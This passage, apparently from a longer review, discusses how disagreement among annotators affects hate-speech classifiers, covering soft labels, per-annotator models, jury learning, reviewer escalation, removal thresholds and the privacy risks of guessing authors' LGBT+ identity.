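Low agreement between annotators therefore doesn't prove that a classifier can't improve. But in the example, a classifier that sides with the majority can agree with annotators at most 84% of the time, because it still disagrees with those who were outvoted.

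### Matching a majority, a person or a rule

If the aim is to match the majority view in a population, disagreement does not in principle limit a classifier's accuracy. The classifier could give the majority's answer every time, even on posts that divide people 51 to 49. This is hard to check, because gold labels from a few annotators will often differ from the majority's answer.

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can't match more than 84% of individual people's labels in the example, but one that gives different people different answers could. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic. Choosing a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%. The remaining limit is people's own inconsistency. In Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data,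 a label had on average a 12% chance of differing from the annotator's usual answer, so a program that always predicted each annotator's usual answer would match about 88% of the labels. Personalized answers suit filters that users set for themselves, but they can't help a platform decide whether to delete a post for everyone.

A classifier can be more accurate than any of its annotators if the rule it applies has a definite answer. Suppose a rule bans calls to exclude trans people from sport, and each annotator independently applies it correctly 80% of the time. A majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. If the majority votes are used as the correct labels, a classifier that always applied the rule correctly would score only about 90%, because about 10% of the labels would be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a proof that accuracy against combined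 human labels can be a lower bound on true accuracy.

That reasoning doesn't work for a rule such as "remove demeaning posts", because people can follow it faithfully and still disagree about the brother's marriage. Adding a definition may not fix this, since Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

Even a precise rule may change. A classifier that perfectly applied Meta's rules from before January 2025 would remove posts that the company now allows, even if nobody's opinion of those posts had changed.

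## What can replace a single correct label?

Researchers have to decide what their labels are for before they can replace the single label. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, where annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive labelling, where they give their own opinions.

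A company that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. If two annotators disagree about whether a post breaks the rule, either one of them made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the company can try to fix either problem. Users can also read the rule and criticise it. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know, for example, whether gay and straight people object to the same jokes. A majority vote would discard the disagreement that the researcher wants to study.

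Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets do neither properly. The Portuguese student volunteers, for example, labelled hate speech according to their own opinions, but each tweet ended up with one label.

### What detailed guidelines can do

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

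| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. People given only the definition disagreed about much the same tweets as people giving their own opinions, so they were probably relying on their opinions too. The detailed guidelines made a large difference. The kappas imply that when one annotator gave the rarer of the two answers, a second agreed about 82% of the time with detailed guidelines and about 36% of the time when giving opinions.

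High agreement among annotators doesn't make the guidelines right. Prescriptive labelling is also limited because no guidelines cover every post, while descriptive labelling may need dozens or hundreds of annotators per post to represent the range of opinion. Wang and colleagues think small, carefully chosen groups suit prescriptive labelling and larger, more varied groups suit descriptive labelling.

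*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording both the label for each post and the guideline that applies to it. When a rule changes, as Meta's did, a company with such records could find and relabel only the affected posts.

### Training on the split vote

Suppose five annotators label the comment "Marriage is a man and a woman. The rest is a disease." Three choose derogation and two choose neutral. Ordinary training would use only the majority label, derogation, while soft-label training would use a target of 0.6 for derogation and 0.4 for neutral.

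The program predicts a probability *p* that the comment is derogation. A formula called cross-entropy then gives it a penalty, using natural logarithms:

penalty = −0.6 × ln(*p*) − 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*)

| Predicted probability of derogation | Penalty with the winning label only | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Training adjusts the program to reduce the penalty. Training on the winning label therefore moves the prediction towards certainty, while training on the soft label moves it towards 0.6, where the penalty for this comment is lowest.

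In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested this on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The table shows the average results for two Arabic language models.

| Labels used in training | Macro F1 | Average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes |
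|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 25 percentage points |
| Soft label | 0.774 | 23 percentage points |
| Each annotator's label | 0.774 | 22 percentage points |

The gain in macro F1 is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, perhaps because a program that learns to make less confident predictions also makes them for plain insults.

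Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that models with similar macro F1 scores can make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than the small trained models, but it wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. The small models more often missed implied sexism. The comments were labelled only for sexism, but religious opinions about homosexuality could plausibly cause the same false alarms.

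### One output for each annotator

A soft label doesn't show who disagreed. A split of three to two looks the same whether or not the two outvoted annotators are the only trans people on the panel. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept this information by giving each annotator a separate output in one program:

1. A shared language model turns the post into numbers. It learns from everybody's labels.
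2. Each annotator's output uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. It learns only from that person's labels.
3. For a new post, the program predicts an answer for every annotator. Its user can take the majority of these answers or look at the split.

This can work only if each annotator is fairly consistent, and the Arabic annotators were. The three Moroccans labelled from 33% to 55% of comments sexist. Yet all nine annotators got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right, and on average they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time. The Moroccans seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, which a program could learn.

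Davani and colleagues tested the method on the Gab data, in which 18 annotators had given an average of about 4,800 labels each. The method's F1 for predicting the majority label was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a program trained on majority labels. Training took 9% longer. Eighteen separate programs took seven times as long to train and scored 53.5, probably because each was trained on only one person's labels.

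The published examples include two posts about sexual orientation. Two thirds of the annotators called "I am so NOT afraid of you gay boy" hateful. The program with separate outputs flagged it, and the ordinary one didn't. But the program with separate outputs also flagged "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct", which no annotator found hateful. The researchers don't report a score for anti-LGBT+ posts as a group.

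Muhumuza and colleagues had less success with HateXplain. It is the closest of these datasets to a test on anti-LGBT+ content because it includes such posts, though there is no separate score for them. The table gives the average confidence for wrong answers on posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive".

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
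|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 58% | 0.71 |
| Soft label | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's label | 55% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't solve the problem and that researchers should change how they collect labels, for instance by using a scale of harm from 1 to 5. That seems too strong for these results. They measured accuracy against the majority of three annotators, but the program with separate outputs averaged its predictions for 106 people. It could predict that group's average view correctly and still often differ from a panel of three. The fall in false confidence is still useful, because a platform needs to know which answers to doubt.

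### Choosing a jury

A program that predicts individual answers can also give some people's answers more weight. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user set the makeup of a jury of, for example, twelve annotators by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The program randomly picks annotators who fit, predicts how toxic each would find the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of these averages and how much the juries differed.

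In the earlier example, 80% of LGBT+ annotators and 30% of others found the post about gay men and nurseries abusive. On a jury with four LGBT+ members and eight others, an average of 47% would vote "abusive". With six of each, the figure would be 55%, so giving two more seats to LGBT+ jurors would reverse the usual verdict. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news site that reserves four of its twelve seats for LGBT+ jurors when an article is about LGBT+ rights. Four seats wouldn't be enough to remove this post if nobody else on the jury were LGBT+.

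The program was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts a single rating for each comment. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individual annotators, which fits the evidence that LGBT+ annotators often disagree with each other.

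Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. Compared with the annotators in the training data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, 13.6% of the decisions differed from the standard classifier's. The researchers didn't compare the moderators' juries with an ordinary jury in the same program, so some of those differences may have come from the program rather than the choice of jurors. They reported accuracy by race and politics, and for men and women, but not for non-binary or LGBT+ annotators, so it isn't clear how well the program would predict the judgments of LGBT+ jurors.

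### How well can programs predict individual people?

The Learning with Disagreements competitions test these methods on shared datasets. The 2023 edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), concentrated on subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. The 2025 edition had no hate speech at all. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report how well 15 teams predicted either the split of votes or individual annotators' answers. The results for individual answers were:

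| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Error of the best system | Error if the program always gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 15.6% of the scale | 23.9% of the scale |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 8.0% of the scale | 36.2% of the scale |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

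The irony result is probably the most relevant to hate speech, since it comes from yes-or-no judgments of social media posts by hundreds of people. Only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and the gain was under three percentage points. The much better results in the last two rows come from just four annotators, who also wrote explanations that the leading systems could use.

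The competition's overall winner gave a large language model many examples of an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict that person's next one. Adding the annotator's age, gender or other characteristics made almost no difference, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. All the annotators in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's views.

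These methods also seem to work least well for the people they are supposed to help, those whom majority voting already overrules. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, several of them about hate speech. Predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with others, though the difference was modest. For a yes-or-no classifier, the average effect would be about 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement.

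### How many labels does each person have to give?

Models of individual annotators may need more labels than most annotators provide. In a dataset on emotions that Davani and colleagues used, some of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 100 labels, and separate outputs did better than ordinary training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four, though most of the differences were small.

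Lowmanstone and colleagues, however, found no significant link between how many labels a person gave and how well the algorithms predicted that person's labels. Some algorithms can make up for missing labels by learning from people with similar views. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing labels, so their result doesn't prove that a few labels per person are enough.

Programs can also model groups of annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this approach outperformed both majority voting and individual models, with less computation. It seems a sensible compromise, although a group large enough to model may still hide a minority's views. For example, a few trans annotators could be grouped with people who share their views on racism but not on transphobia.

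### Sending disputed posts to reviewers

A platform could use a program to handle the easy posts and send the disputed ones to human reviewers, provided the program can tell the two apart.

Davani and colleagues treated disagreement among their program's outputs as a sign that the majority prediction might be wrong. The variance among outputs averaged 0.170 when that prediction was wrong and 0.049 when it was correct, out of a maximum of 0.25. Some errors still came with near-unanimous outputs, so those posts would never reach a reviewer if only posts with divided outputs were sent for review.

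Later results are more discouraging. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft labels nor separate outputs reliably identified the comments that divided annotators. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can even be more confident about posts people dispute more. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to reviewers could therefore miss satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs, which most need human judgment.

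Platforms should therefore check any warning sign against real disagreement before relying on it. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes such a test on a hate speech dataset with individual ratings. It treats the quarter of posts with the widest spread of ratings as the ones a system should send for review. The spread is only a rough guide to which posts need review, since people may disagree more about a mild joke than about a credible threat.

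Reviewers can't read every disputed post. Annotators disagreed on a third of the Arabic comments and half of the HateXplain posts. Ordinary traffic contains less abuse, but on a large platform even a small share of disputed posts would be too many to review. Reviewers are most useful for posts that lack context, since disputes about values need a rule rather than another opinion.

### The platform still has to keep or remove the post

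If a model predicts that 60% of people would find a comment abusive, the platform still has to decide what to do with the comment. Majority voting involves the same decision but makes it harder to see, because it fixes the threshold at one half before training begins.

Keeping the split lets the platform choose a threshold for removal and defend it. Suppose the platform decides that removing a post someone finds acceptable is twice as bad as leaving up a post someone finds abusive. If *p* is the share of people who find the post abusive, the harm is 2 × (1 − *p*) from removing it and *p* from leaving it up. Removal is better only when *p* is above two thirds. The wedding comment, at 0.6, would stay up, although a majority vote would remove it. The platform could choose a lower threshold for possible threats, or put a warning on posts in the middle.

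A threshold works only if the predicted share is accurate. In the Arabic data, even the best of the three methods was off by 22 percentage points on average, so when it predicts 60%, the true share could easily be 40% or 80%. Thresholds also make little sense for a precise rule. If a platform bans calls for violence against trans people, a call for violence breaks the rule no matter how many people find it funny. It seems better to use people's opinions to write the rules and prescriptive labels to enforce them.

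### Who chooses the jury?

Whoever chooses the jury can largely determine the outcome. A platform could exclude trans people out of hostility, or include people who hate them out of carelessness. Gordon and colleagues accept this. Their main reply is that ordinary training also has a jury, the annotators, which nobody chose deliberately and which was 74% white in their training data.

They propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries, let users try alternatives and allow people to object. Their program can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. If replacing one juror would keep a post up, its author has reasonable grounds for an appeal.

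Publishing the jury's composition shows who was chosen but doesn't make the choice fair. A company could also use the jury to avoid blame by presenting its own decision as the community's verdict. The simulated jurors never discuss the case, and the real annotators may not know how the platform is using their answers. Gordon and colleagues say the organisation that deploys the classifier remains responsible.

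### Guessing who is LGBT+

Some systems estimate whether a post's author is LGBT+ to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, one team used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to predict from each author's post and biography whether the person belonged to the LGBT community. The model classified the author as LGBT in about 40% of the Italian and 41% of the Spanish examples. The team then trained a smaller program to reproduce these predictions and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs.

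The combined system did no better than the team's simpler one. Its average macro F1 on the development data was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler system. Neither difference was statistically significant. The combined system also labelled some openly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one hoping that the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. The team suggests that information about the author may have outweighed the hostile words.

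The team acknowledges that profiling users raises problems of privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification. It used its guesses about users only for training and published no results about individual users. The team states on its project page that the system is not meant to identify or expose anyone as LGBT+.

These precautions are reasonable for a research project, but they don't remove the danger. The method produces a yes-or-no guess about each author along the way, and anyone could do the same with the published instructions. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a leaked list of guesses could put people at risk, even if the guesses were wrong. Because the method didn't improve the results, using it on a real platform is hard to justify.

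Annotators face a related risk. A jury with LGBT+ seats requires somebody to record which annotators are LGBT+, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover this information. Davani and colleagues add that a model of one person's answers can reveal that person's views, especially when there are few annotators. Researchers can store identities separately and ask for consent, but if a dataset has only three trans annotators, they will still have little anonymity.
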